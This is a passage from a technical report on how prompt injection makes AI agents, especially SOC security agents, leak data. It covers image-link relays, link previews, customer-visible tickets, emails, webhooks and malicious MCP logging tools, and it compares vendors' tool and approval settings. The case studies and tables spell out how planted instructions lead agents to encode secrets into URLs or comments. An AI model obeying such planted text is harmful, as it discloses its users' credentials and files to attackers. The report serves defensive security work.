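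Microsoft had a filter that turned image code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but it ran only after the model had finished writing. The page displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so the browser requested the image before the filter ran. In May 2025, Willison had noted a similar weakness in GitLab's assistant, Duo. Duo's page also displayed text as it arrived, which could bypass a filter for dangerous web code.

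The content security policy still blocked the attacker's domain, but it permitted Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from a supplied address to analyse it. The image link in Copilot's answer pointed to Bing and included the address of a picture on the attacker's server, with the email's title in that address. When Bing requested the picture, the attacker received the title without the victim's browser contacting the attacker's server. Ravia had published the list of nearly thirty permitted domains, including Bing, a year earlier, so anyone looking for this kind of relay could have started there.

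Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 4, 2026) records no exploitation and says the company has fully mitigated the flaw, so customers don't need to do anything. It rates the flaw critical but scores it at only 6.5. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to the one click the attack needed.

### Why a list of trusted domains was not enough

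A content security policy controls where the browser sends its request, but not what the receiving server does next. Teams and Bing both had ordinary reasons to fetch addresses for their users, which made them usable as relays. Whoever writes the list of allowed domains therefore has to check what the services on each domain do, as well as who owns it. This is hard when one entry covers every address under a domain as large as bing.com.

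An allowed domain can also change owners. Salesforce's policy for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, still permitted a domain whose registration had expired. In September 2025 Willison described how researchers from Noma Security had registered that domain and used an image to send sales leads' email addresses to it. They had planted the instruction for the agent in a web form that anyone could fill in to contact a company's sales team. Salesforce corrected its list of permitted domains and added a control on the URLs its agents could produce.

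Blocking all images from other websites is simpler, and a SOC would lose little because incident summaries rarely need them. Some products still loaded them years after the first demonstrations. In December 2025, PromptArmor reported the leak in HuggingChat, a chat app that offers many models. *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* says the company behind the app never responded. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT was automatically loading images from web pages it had summarised and showing their links as clickable. That research was mainly about phishing, so it is weaker evidence that private text could still get out.

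Attackers could influence Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud administrators, by planting text in a log entry. The GrafanaGhost attack of 2026 used an image to take data from a monitoring system.

### When the assistant makes the request itself

Even if a chat page blocked every image and link, an assistant could still leak data through its tools. ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers reported in June 2025, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and then visit a web address containing what it had found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the agent's own servers. So the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its computers might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed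 the flaw in early August, and there is no public evidence of victims.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar attack on the consumer version of Copilot. One click on a link ran the attacker's instruction, which made Copilot search the victim's connected Gmail account, encode a message and put it in a web address. Copilot then opened the address with the tool it normally used to summarise web pages. In one example, a 41-character message containing a password became 56 characters of Base64 in an otherwise ordinary request. Filtering Copilot's answers would not have stopped the leak, because the tool sent the password without displaying it. A security agent that can open suspicious links has a similar tool. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025 and saw no sign that anyone had exploited it before Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026.

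## The outbound tools security agents were given, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, several large vendors sold security agents that, as delivered, mostly read data and wrote verdicts. Customers usually added tools for opening tickets, posting messages and sending email later, by connecting the agent to services their security teams already used. The customer's configuration, as well as the product, therefore affects what an attacker can make an agent send.

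### What works on the first day

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts whenever a supported alert appears and decides whether the alert reflects a real attack. It closes false alarms itself, leaves real attacks open for an analyst, and explains its verdict in the incident record. Microsoft gives the agent three plugins, or sets of tools: one for Defender, the product that raises the alerts, one for threat intelligence, and one for the agent's own functions. None is for chat, email or an outside ticketing system. The agent needs permission to read security data and manage alerts. To triage phishing reports, it also needs permission to read the contents of employees' email.

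Google's equivalent has four built-in tools, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. It can search the SIEM, explain a command, reconstruct the sequence of programs behind an alert, and look up suspicious domains, links and files in Google's threat intelligence, which includes VirusTotal. The lookups are an outbound channel, but it is narrow because the agent can't choose which service receives them and Google already hosts the SIEM.

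By default, CrowdStrike's ready-made agents can only produce information, summaries and recommendations, according to the company's *Charlotte AI*. An authorised member of the security team must configure and approve any action that affects the organisation's systems.

Palo Alto Networks gives its customers more tools to start with. Its agents work through "actions", each of which wraps a script, command, playbook or AI prompt. More than 50 come with Cortex XSIAM, the company's SIEM platform, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions*. The ready-made agent for investigating cases has an action that creates tickets in ServiceNow, a widely used ticketing system. The customer must first install and configure the software that connects to ServiceNow, according to the company's *Manage agents*.

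At least one Microsoft agent, the Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent, sends email as part of its job. It researches current threats to the customer, decides what to include in a report, and emails the report. A person enters the address of a colleague or mailing list during setup, according to Microsoft's *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent (standalone experience)*.

### What customers can add

During the public preview of its first six security agents, Microsoft told customers that the agents did not support plugins. Its newer documentation describes plugins as a normal part of an agent. Plugins can connect an agent to Microsoft's products, other companies' services and public websites, and customers can write their own.

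A customer can also turn a workflow in Logic Apps, Microsoft's general automation service, into a tool for an agent. The agent starts the workflow by sending data to a web address, as a webhook does. Microsoft suggests using these workflows to open incidents in Jira or ServiceNow. In another of its examples, the workflow analyses a risky user and, once someone confirms, emails options for dealing with that user.

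CrowdStrike's customers can build agents without writing code and choose which tools each one may use. CrowdStrike offers connectors for ticketing and collaboration services. It also supports MCP, so its agents can call outside tools and outside agents can call CrowdStrike's tools.

Palo Alto Networks also uses MCP to add tools. In September 2026 it described ready-made connections to GitHub, ServiceNow, Cloudflare and Atlassian, which makes Jira. It also offers a general connection for any other MCP server. Palo Alto Networks' *Orchestrating the Agentic SOC* (2026) explains that the software checks each server hourly for new or changed tools and turns them into actions. A customer must attach a new action to a custom agent before that agent can use it. A changed tool may already be attached to an agent, so the agent's abilities could change after someone has reviewed them.

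Torq, an independent company that sells security automation, leaves most of the choice of tools to whoever builds the agent. Its catalogue, *Connect Your Entire Security Stack in Minutes*, includes Jira, ServiceNow, Slack, Microsoft Teams, Discord and Gmail. It also includes urlscan.io, where security tools had published private links.

### Connectors built for playbooks

SOAR platforms had most of these connections before vendors added agents, because playbooks needed to open tickets, post to chat and query outside services. Ariel Blaier is the lead product manager for Cortex AgentiX, Palo Alto Networks' platform for building and running security agents. In the company's *Cortex AgentiX* (2026), he said customers already had "a goldmine" of scripts, playbooks and integrations, so his team wrapped them as actions that a model could call. The company's *Get Started with Cortex AgentiX* puts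 the number of available integrations and automations in the thousands.

Other vendors also reused their existing connections. Torq's agents can call the steps and workflows that customers already use for automation. Elastic, which makes search and security software, uses the same Microsoft Teams connector for agents and scripted workflows. Elastic's *Microsoft Teams connector* lists sending messages, looking up users and creating chats among the connector's abilities.

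A playbook's author chooses the recipient and the fields in advance. In the invented incident, a playbook might open a ticket in the infrastructure team's queue with host A's name and the alert number. It would fill in the same two fields for every alert of that type, whatever else was in the case file. An agent with the same connector may be able to choose whether to open a ticket, which queue to use and what to write. If the cloud key pair is in its context, it can put the key pair in the ticket description.

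The agent's freedom depends on how the builder sets up each field. Torq's *AI Tools* gives three options for a required field: the builder can enter a fixed value, take the value from other data in the workflow, or let the agent choose it. The builder can also switch off optional fields.

Torq's email tool takes a list of recipients, a subject and a body, and sends the message without needing an outside email service. The builder can let the agent write the body but set the SOC's own address as the recipient, so that the agent can email only the SOC. If the builder also lets the agent choose the recipients, the agent can email anyone.

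Microsoft's Logic Apps tools similarly separate settings, such as which workflow to run, from inputs that the model fills in. In Microsoft's example, the only input is a user group's identifier. An email workflow could contain a fixed address or take the address as an input.

Palo Alto gives every action a strict definition of the data it accepts and returns. Blaier said this helps the model understand what a tool does and how to call it. But a definition that requires a valid email address would also accept the attacker's address.

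Google also lets customers use its agent as one step in a playbook. The agent returns a verdict and a confidence level, and the playbook's author decides in advance how the playbook responds to each result. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* gives an example in which the playbook isolates the machine or blocks the user if the agent finds a real attack, closes the alert if the agent is confident it is a false alarm, and sends it to an analyst if the agent is less confident. A manipulated agent could send the playbook down the wrong branch but could not add a recipient. However, if the author had the playbook copy the agent's written explanation into an outside ticket, the agent would control some of the text that left the SOC.

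### Which actions wait for approval

Palo Alto Networks marks some actions as sensitive, and a person must approve these each time. It marks its built-in actions this way if they "affect system reality", for example by isolating a computer or revoking someone's access. Customers decide whether to mark the actions they create. The company's *Agentic Assistant security* states that sensitive actions "never run automatically", but an administrator can remove the mark, and Blaier said customers could let an agent carry out a whole plan without confirmation.

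An action can leak data without changing any system. A lookup that carries a password to an attacker's server, for example, may leave every system in the company as it was. Microsoft's preview documentation had a similar weakness. It assured customers that none of the six agents took an action that could not be undone, and gave the example of a changed alert status, which an analyst can easily change back. But one of those agents emailed the weekly threat briefing, and a disclosure can't be undone once the recipient has read it. The risk is small when a person has fixed the recipient, but it would be much larger if the agent could choose.

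Palo Alto is more cautious with tools imported through MCP and marks all of them as sensitive at first. In its demonstration, an agent had to ask for approval just to list the Jira issues from the past 30 days. An administrator can remove the mark from actions that seem safe to automate. The company also suggests setting up two connections to Atlassian, one read-only and one that can also write.

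Whether a Torq agent's actions need approval depends on what the customer builds. Torq's *AI Agents FAQs* describes guardrails as explicit instructions in an agent's configuration, backed up by its limited set of tools, access policies and, "when required", approval steps inside those tools. The instructions are weaker protection than the limited set of tools, because planted text may override instructions that the model reads, but an agent cannot call a tool that the software has not given it.

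In *Agentic AI Security Guardrails*, Noam Cohen, Torq's director of AI, describes an agent that finds signs of a stolen login. It can end an ordinary employee's session and reset the password on its own, but it needs an analyst's approval first if the account belongs to an executive. The approval protects against locking out an executive by mistake. A customer who also wanted to check outgoing messages would have to add approval for those separately.

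Microsoft requires a different kind of approval for some agents built by its partners. If such an agent uses a Microsoft tool and reads data from Microsoft's security products, a Global Administrator must grant the permissions before anyone can finish setting it up, according to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*. This approval covers the agent's access to data and doesn't require a person to check each message it later sends.

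### Whose access the agent uses

An agent has to sign in to read data. Microsoft lets an administrator either create an identity for the agent with only the permissions it needs, or connect the agent to an existing user account, in which case it inherits that user's access. Microsoft recommends a separate identity but offers this option only for agents it built itself, so partners' agents use an existing account.

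An agent that uses an analyst's account can read everything the analyst can, including cases unrelated to its task. Other systems may also record the agent's actions under the analyst's name, which makes it harder to tell later who did what. To reduce both problems, Microsoft advises customers who run its triage agent under a user account to create a dedicated account with few permissions and a recognisable name.

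Palo Alto's custom agents have no more permissions than the person who created them. Its ready-made agents have their own roles, but the permissions of the person using them still limit what they can do. This also applies to requests from Slack, where the person's email address must match their address in AgentiX. The audit record names both the agent and the user who called it. These rules should stop a junior analyst from using an agent to get around their own restrictions. They do less to stop the confused deputy problem that prompt injection creates, because an agent answering a senior analyst's harmless question might read a planted instruction while it has that analyst's access.

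The connector may use yet another account. When someone connects AgentiX to Atlassian, they enter credentials that affect which Jira projects the agent can reach. Similarly, when a Logic Apps workflow starts a Security Copilot agent, the agent runs under one identity and the connector signs in with another, according to Microsoft's *Trigger Security Copilot agents from Azure Logic Apps*. A company that reviews only the agent's own permissions can therefore miss part of what the agent can do.

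Moving a finding to another service also changes who can read it. Microsoft requires anyone viewing its triage agent's results to have at least the same permissions as the agent. If a workflow copies the results into a Jira ticket, Jira's settings determine who can read them, which may include contractors or staff from other departments.

### Eight outbound channels

The table describes common setups for each channel. Where the agent chooses a field's value, a builder may be able to fix that value in advance.

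| Channel | Ordinary use | Who chooses the destination | Text it can carry | Who can read the result | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Hand work to another team | An administrator chooses the service; the agent may choose the queue or assignee | A title, a long description, comments and sometimes files | Anyone with access to the queue, including any outsiders it admits | The ticket and its edit history |
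| Chat | Alert analysts or question an employee | An administrator chooses the workspace; the agent may choose the channel or person | A message, often with links or files | Channel members, and the owner of any linked site that the chat service previews | The message, unless someone deletes it |
| Email | Send a report or warning | A person in advance, or the agent if it fills in the recipient | Up to the whole case file | The recipients and anyone they forward it to | Delivery logs and often a sent copy |
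| Webhook | Start a workflow in another program | Usually the person who set it up; the agent if it can supply the address | Any data the receiving program accepts | The receiving program's operator and users | Logs at the receiver, and at the sender if it keeps them |
| Enrichment lookup | Check a suspicious address, domain, file or link | The tool's maker usually chooses the service; the agent chooses the query | A hash, a name or a full link | The service's operator and sometimes its other users or the domain's owner | The service's query history and any log of the tool call |
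| Web fetch | Read or scan a suspicious page | The agent, often using a link from the evidence | Often 2,000 characters or more in the address | The website's owner, and the scanning service if there is one | A request in the website's log and perhaps the fetching server's |
| Model or AI service | Interpret evidence and write summaries | Usually an administrator | Everything the agent passes to the model | The service's operator, within the limits of its contract | Usage records, and the full text if the service or platform keeps it |
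| Script execution | Do work that no ready-made tool covers | The script's author, who may be the agent | Anything the script can read | Anyone who controls a server the script can reach | The script and its output; network logs if the company keeps them |

A script with network access can send email, call a webhook or fetch a page, so script execution can reproduce several of the other channels. Torq's *Build Automations* lists steps for running Python, JavaScript, PowerShell and Bash. If a builder gives an agent one of these steps as a tool and lets it write the code, limits on the agent's email tool may do little to prevent leaks. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents* describes a ready-made agent that writes and updates Python scripts from plain-language requests. Writing a script does not send anything by itself, but customers can also register scripts as actions for agents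 to run.

Every security agent must send text to a model, which may belong to another company. According to Torq's *AI agents bring adaptive intelligence into your workflows*, customers can use models Torq offers from suppliers such as OpenAI and Google, or use their own subscription. Palo Alto says AgentiX processes prompts only to produce the immediate response and does not share them with third parties. An attacker normally can't read what a model supplier receives, so this channel is less useful for theft than an email to an address the attacker chooses, but the customer may still be disclosing much of a case file to the supplier.

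Torq logs an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and Microsoft records its triage agent's decisions and actions in an audit log. Customers have to turn on audit logging for Google's triage agent. If an agent sends data to a website it was already supposed to investigate, an analyst may need to read the full address in the log to notice the theft.

Limits on the number of tool calls would not stop most leaks. Torq lets a builder give an agent any number of tools but allows the agent at most 25 tool calls per run. Twenty-five domain name lookups could leak at most a few thousand characters, but a single email could carry the 30,000-character case file from the earlier example.

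### The case for giving agents these tools

Vendors promote security agents mainly for their speed. CrowdStrike reports that the fastest criminal intruders in 2025 took 27 seconds to spread beyond the first system they broke into. Google announced in June 2026 that its agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. CrowdStrike says its triage agent's decisions match those of the company's expert analysts more than 98% of the time. It also advertises 70% less manual investigation work and 90% shorter response times, though both figures come from customers' own assessments.

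Blaier argues that nobody can write a playbook for every turn an investigation might take. He recommends playbooks for predictable, high-volume work such as sorting phishing reports, and agents for cases where the next step depends on the result of the last one. He also expects agents to spare analysts from copying information between screens.

Cohen emphasises that agents can escalate problems they are not allowed to fix. An agent that finds a badly configured cloud system can identify the responsible team, write to them and wait for an answer, so the analyst doesn't have to track down the right person. He also reports, from conversations with 450 security leaders, that 56% of organisations already use agents in their SOC.

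These are good reasons to use agents, but the evidence on speed is mostly about triage, which needs few outbound tools. Google's documentation for its 60-second investigations lists no tool for sending messages. An agent can also explain a command, write a database query, or draft an incident report inside the SOC's own system without contacting anyone outside the investigation. It may need enrichment lookups to judge an unfamiliar domain or file, but it doesn't need an email account.

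For other jobs, an agent needs an outbound tool but doesn't need to choose the recipient freely. Torq has a ready-made agent that posts a daily summary of the SOC's work in Slack, and a person could choose the channel once. A person could also set the recipient for alerts to the analyst on call, or for tickets that always go to the same team. AgentiX also has Quick Actions, which Palo Alto Networks' *Key components and concepts* describes as preset commands for basic tasks such as creating a ticket or sending a Slack message.

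Some jobs need a different recipient each time. Another of Torq's ready-made agents interviews employees about suspicious activity on their accounts, so it has to reach whichever employee the alert concerns. Even then, the workflow could look up the account's owner in the company's staff directory and fill in the address, so the agent would only have to write the questions.

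## Leaks through chat, tickets, email and webhooks, 2025–2026

Fixing the recipient of an agent's messages stops it from writing to strangers, but data can still leave the company. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted data from agents that had posted only in a private chat channel or sent messages only to their own users. They attacked coding agents, office assistants and a simulated customer support agent rather than security agents, so further conditions would have to hold for each theft to work in a SOC.

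### A private channel that leaked

When Anthropic introduced MCP, it also published example servers, programs that connect a model to a particular service. One let an agent read and post messages in Slack. In 2025, Johann Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* that this server could leak data to outsiders. Anthropic had stopped maintaining it a few weeks earlier, but people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week.

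An administrator could limit the server to posting in a single private channel. Rehberger points out that a team might then feel safe letting the agent post without approval, since the worst outcome would seem to be an odd message to colleagues.

In one demonstration, a user of Claude Desktop, a general assistant, asked it to summarise a document and post the summary for the team. Claude followed an instruction planted in the document. It read the latest message in another Slack channel, put that message into the address of a link to Rehberger's website, and posted the link in the private channel. Slack then fetched the link to build a preview, which sent the message to Rehberger's web server without anyone clicking the link.

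Rehberger also tried the attack on Claude Code, a coding agent. An instruction written in invisible characters in a source code file made the agent find a developer's API key and post it in a link. If such a link leads to an image, Slack makes several requests, so the secret arrives more than once.

The company's network monitoring would have recorded little unusual traffic, because the agent connected only to Slack, as it was supposed to, and Slack's servers sent the request to the attacker. Unlike in the 2024 Slack AI attack, the attacker did not need a Slack account.

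Rehberger reported the flaw on May 27, 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later and did not plan to release a patch. Rehberger does not know whether his report was the reason for the archiving. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists all default installations as affected and rates the severity 9.3 out of 10, while Rehberger rated it 7.5.

An app that posts to Slack can fix this with two settings that turn off link and image previews for each message. When Rehberger added them to the server, Slack stopped fetching the link. Willison (2024) had passed on Rehberger's recommendation of the same settings in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, nine months before the report. Rehberger also suggests that the server could allow previews only for approved domains.

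A security agent would be open to this attack if it could write its own Slack messages, post them without approval, and use a connector that leaves link previews on. The first two conditions are easy to meet because posting summaries for analysts is one of the most common jobs for such an agent. Setting the channel in advance, as a customer might for a daily summary, would not prevent the attack. A customer can test the third condition by having the connector post a link to a web server they control and checking whether Slack requests the link.

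### Tokens in a customer's comment thread

The person who opens a customer support ticket may be outside the company and can normally read the replies, so an attacker can collect stolen data by opening a ticket and waiting for an answer.

In TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, researchers at the security company Trend Micro tested this on a simulated support desk. An agent read incoming tickets from a database and replied in comments that customers could see. The same database held a table of login tokens and API keys that the agent's account could read but customers could not. The agent reached the database through an MCP server advertised as read-only.

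The researchers submitted a ticket that looked like an internal procedure. The agent followed it and made two calls to the database. The first read every secret in the table of tokens, and the second wrote them all into a comment on the ticket. The attacker could then read them by opening the ticket on the support website.

The second call should have failed because the server placed each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands that can read data but not change it. But the server accepted several commands in one query, so one command could end the transaction and let the rest run without the restriction. The security company Datadog had disclosed this flaw in August 2025. Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, still offered a vulnerable copy with more than 100,000 downloads when TrendAI reported it on January 28, 2026. Docker confirmed the flaw two days later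 and then removed the copy.

An attacker would not need the flaw to exploit many real support agents, because an agent that replies to customers must be allowed to write comments.

Park explains in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* why ordinary defences would miss the theft. The ticket contained nothing that a web filter would recognise as an attack, and the audit log showed the agent using its own account for routine work. Limiting the agent's outgoing connections would not have helped, because the attacker collected the tokens from the company's own website.

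Park also argues that role-based permissions do not solve the problem, because they control which tables an agent can open but not which rows. That is a fair point about other customers' tickets, which are in a table the agent needs. The argument is less convincing for the login tokens, because an agent does not need access to the token table to sort support tickets, and removing that access would have stopped this theft.

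An attacker can also get data out through text other than a comment thread, if the agent writes that text and the company displays it. In another TrendAI test, a simulated bank used an agent to copy details from customers' passports into a database. The researchers hid an instruction in a passport image, and the agent copied other customers' details into a field of the attacker's own record. The website then showed that record to the attacker for confirmation. TrendAI tried 200 instructions on 13 models, and most vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data.

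### Two earlier demonstrations

The ticket attack had been demonstrated about a year earlier. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes how the security company General Analysis demonstrated it against Supabase, a database provider for applications. A developer asks Cursor, a coding agent, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions for the agent to read a private table of tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The database limits which rows each customer can read, but Cursor is using a privileged account that bypasses those limits.

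Supabase responded that September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which says no customer had reported a leak of this kind. The company had tried wrapping database query results in warnings that told the model not to follow any commands inside them, and had experimented with models that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and Supabase now advises customers never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live data a business runs on). Companies that use a security agent can't follow that advice, because the agent has to investigate live systems.

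Willison notes that Supabase's read-only setting would have removed the agent's way to send data out. TrendAI's later test shows that this depends on how the software enforces the setting. In read-only mode, Supabase runs queries as a database user without write permission. Ending a transaction would not give that user new permissions, so the trick that worked on the Docker copy should fail.

In June 2025 researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated a similar theft from Jira Service Management, Jira's help-desk version. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe an outsider who submits a ticket containing a planted instruction. When a support engineer uses Claude to handle the ticket through Atlassian's MCP server, Claude follows the instruction with the engineer's permissions and writes internal data into the ticket. The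 outsider, who never connects to the MCP server, can then read the data there.

Waizel and colleagues found many companies' service portals with an ordinary web search. They suggest blocking any MCP call that creates, adds or edits something, or at least raising an alert. Blocking would also stop an agent from doing legitimate work on tickets. An alert would let that work continue, but the agent's comment might already be public by the time somebody saw the alert.

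### Internal notes and public replies

Help desk software usually lets staff write internal notes for colleagues and public replies to customers. Atlassian's *How to update comments restriction in Jira through the REST API* explains that every comment in Jira Service Management is one or the other. It also warns that moving a ticket out of Jira Service Management into another type of Jira project removes the restriction from its internal notes by default.

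An agent can expose internal notes to customers even when nobody is attacking it. In March 2026 an Atlassian user was building an agent with the company's official MCP server to sort tickets and send first replies. Dejan (2026), in *MCP Server for JSM*, complained that the server could not write internal notes. Every comment went to the customer as a public reply and triggered an email, so a note to the developers about a suspected bug would have gone to the customer too.

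Another user, in *Claude MCP enhancement*, traced the problem to the tool's use of Jira's standard programming interface for comments. Internal notes require a separate interface for service desks. The tool's setting for restricting who could see a comment made no difference. In June another customer asked when Atlassian would support internal notes. An answer in *Atlassian MCP connector with Claude* (Duong, 2026) suggested having Claude draft the note and a person post it.

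These reports come from customers, not Atlassian, and the tool's behaviour may vary between versions. In *MCP tool addCommentToJiraIssue cannot create or update public comments*, a user describes the opposite fault, in which the tool could write only restricted comments. A company that depends on the difference between public and restricted comments therefore needs to test it again after an update.

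The fault could matter to a SOC because, according to Atlassian, the same MCP server also gives agents access to alerts, on-call schedules and incident queues. For example, a customer might report that the web server in the invented incident was behaving strangely, and an agent might add what it took to be an internal note saying that host B could be compromised too. If the tool posted the note as a public reply, whoever opened the ticket would receive that finding by email, even if that person was an intruder.

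### Tickets that copy themselves

People outside a company may be able to read a ticket that looks internal if the company automatically copies tickets between systems. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* gives the example of a company that uses Zendesk to talk to customers and Jira to organise its developers' work. Anyone can create a Zendesk ticket by emailing the support address, and the company's software then copies it into Jira. A developer's agent finds it there among tickets written by colleagues. If the software also copies in the other direction, a comment that the agent adds in Jira may appear in Zendesk, where the customer can read it.

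In a test by Zenity Labs, Cursor refused a ticket that openly asked for API keys. It complied with a second ticket that described the secret without naming it, and found a login token in the company's code. The attacker could then collect the token from a comment or have Cursor send it in a web request.

In another test, Cursor found dummy cloud credentials outside the project and prepared to send them to an external website. It did not send them because the researcher had left manual approval on. Developers often turn approval off because confirming every tool call is tiring. Cursor's team replied that this was a known issue and that users should connect only to sources with trusted content.

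An intruder who attacks a web server usually has no ticket to read. To steal a security agent's findings through a ticket, the intruder would need one that outsiders can see and the agent can write to. A company that invites the public to report abuse or suspicious emails may have such tickets, as may a security provider that shares tickets with its clients. A SOC can close this route by keeping its queue separate from those tickets and checking that no other system copies the queue. An intruder who had taken over an analyst's account could still read it.

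### A message to the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that does office work with its user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent would ask before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, reported that the agent sent messages to its own user without asking, and that the user had no setting to change this.

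In the demonstration, the victim had uploaded a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. People often download skills from the internet. The attacker's instruction took up five of this one's 81 lines. When the victim asked Cowork to summarize the week's work, Cowork opened the skill and read that it could use an outside service to add document previews to its message.

For each of the victim's recent files, Cowork then obtained a link that lets anyone download the file without logging in. It put these links into the addresses of images on the attacker's website and sent the victim a Teams message containing the images. When the victim opened the message, Teams requested the images, sending the links to the attacker, who could then download the files. PromptArmor says that emails opened in Outlook can leak links in the same way.

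Cowork completed the whole attack in all five of PromptArmor's trials. By default, Microsoft's software chose between two Claude models. When the researchers selected the stronger one, Claude Opus 4.7, it followed the same instruction and found more documents to leak. The victim could expand a record of what Cowork had done, but the record never showed the content of the message.

Leaking a download link also removes the problem of length, because a link to a whole case file fits in one web address.

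Administrators can make the stolen links useless by blocking downloads from a SharePoint site, but this also stops employees from printing or syncing the site's files, or opening them in Word or Excel. More broadly, PromptArmor advises reducing how much each user can read, because Cowork can read almost all of it too.

For a security agent, the planted text would come from a log instead of a skill. The agent would need to put images in an email, and the analyst's email program would have to load them from outside websites. A cautious builder might let the agent email only the SOC's own address, but that would leave this route open. Sending emails as plain text would close it, though an analyst could still click a link in the message. Even without download links, the agent could leak short items, such as a key pair, by writing them into the image addresses.

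### Wrong recipients and forwarding rules

An agent that chooses its own recipients can leak a whole case file without any images. A planted instruction might give it an outside address, perhaps one that differs from a colleague's by a single letter. The agent might also choose a mailing list that sounds internal but includes contractors or suppliers. A person could even email the file to the attacker, if the agent's summary repeats a contact address that the attacker planted.

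Even when an agent emails the right person, an intruder with access to that person's mailbox can create a rule that automatically forwards a copy of every message mentioning the incident to another address. The agent's log will show only the correct recipient, because the mail server makes the copy after the agent sends the email.

Administrators can block automatic forwarding to addresses outside the company. That would not stop an intruder from reading the mailbox directly, as Midnight Blizzard did at Microsoft, so a SOC that suspects its email is compromised needs another channel for the agent's reports.

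### A logging tool that belongs to the attacker

A logging tool, like a webhook, sends data to whoever operates the receiving end. Companies use both for audit records and monitoring, so an extra call to either may look routine. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent would use an attacker's logging tool.

The attacker runs an MCP server that the company has already connected to its agent. Before the agent starts work, its model receives a description of every available tool. The attacker hides an instruction in one of these descriptions to call the logging tool at a specified point, presents the call as compulsory, and gives a formal reason such as an audit requirement.

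The agent carries out the user's task with its other tools. Just before answering, it calls the logging tool and sends it the user's request, the name of the last server used for the task, that server's response and the agent's planned answer. The attacker can therefore obtain data from a server they do not control.

Hu and colleagues tested this with 555 tasks, five ordinary MCP servers and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5 could not produce valid tool calls in two of the 20 server-model combinations. In the other 18, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs. When it did, 77% to 96% of the items it passed on were accurate.

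The agent's results would often have given users no reason to suspect anything. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the share of tasks the agent completed changed by less than seven percentage points. The exceptions were GPT-5 with two of the servers, where the share fell by about 20 points. The paper measures leaks separately from completed tasks because an agent can do its job correctly and still disclose the results.

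The attack's success depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. With GPT-4o and the GitHub server, an instruction that only named the logging tool worked at best 12% of the time. Adding the timing, the reason and the pressure raised the best result to 67%. Two older attack methods that the researchers adapted for comparison each worked less than 5% of the time.

Defences that examined the text did badly. One detector missed all 100 malicious descriptions. Another caught 91% of them but also flagged 86% of the harmless ones. Such false alarms are hard to avoid because ordinary descriptions also include instructions on how and when to use a tool. With three other defences, the attack still worked in 55% to 60% of runs, compared with 63% without any defence.

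Hu and colleagues recommend that the software running the agent decide whether to permit a tool call, regardless of the tool's description. It could require separate approval before data from one server goes to another. They did not test this. They measured models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. The attack also worked in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

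*LogJack* points out that Log-To-Leak runs in the opposite direction from an attack through log entries. Data leaves through the logging tool, and the planted text never appears in a log. An attacker who can only send web requests could not repeat the experiment against a security agent. The company would first have to connect the agent to the attacker's server, or the attacker would have to take over a server the agent already used.

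*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP* tested a takeover of this kind. The compromised server offered a hidden logging tool, and agents called it in 90.7% of 360 interactions. The tool captured every banking operation the agents carried out through other servers. A SOC that connects a minor MCP server to its agent may therefore expose what the agent reads from the SIEM.

A planted log entry could be enough to leak data if the agent already had a webhook tool and could choose the destination address. The attacker would then need only somewhere to receive the data.

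### Trusted services and attackers' accounts

The address that receives the leaked data may be on a well-known company's domain. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the planted text from Zenity Labs' first Cursor test, which directed the agent to an address ending in azurewebsites.net. Microsoft owns this domain and hosts its customers' applications there. A company with its own applications on the domain might allowlist all of it, and the agent could then send data to any other Microsoft customer's application there.

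Chat webhooks can create the same problem. Slack's webhook addresses all start with the same domain, and the rest of the address determines which workspace receives the message. An attacker can create a free workspace and get an address that looks almost identical to the SOC's. Encryption usually hides everything after the domain from a firewall, so the firewall cannot distinguish between the two workspaces.

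Sometimes the credentials, not the address, determine which storage account receives a file. If the agent can choose which key to use, the planted instruction can include the attacker's key. The agent would then connect to the usual address but save the file in the attacker's account. A connector that always uses the company's credentials prevents this, as long as the agent has no other tool, such as a script, that can reach the same service.

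### Speed, accounts and human action

The table compares the documented attacks. It assumes that the agent has read the planted text and can use the relevant tool without approval.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Whether a person must act | When the data arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack link preview | A website, but no Slack account | No | When Slack fetches the link, usually within seconds |
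| Customer-visible ticket | A way to open a ticket and read its comments | Only the attacker, who opens the ticket | When the agent posts the comment, or later if another system has to copy it |
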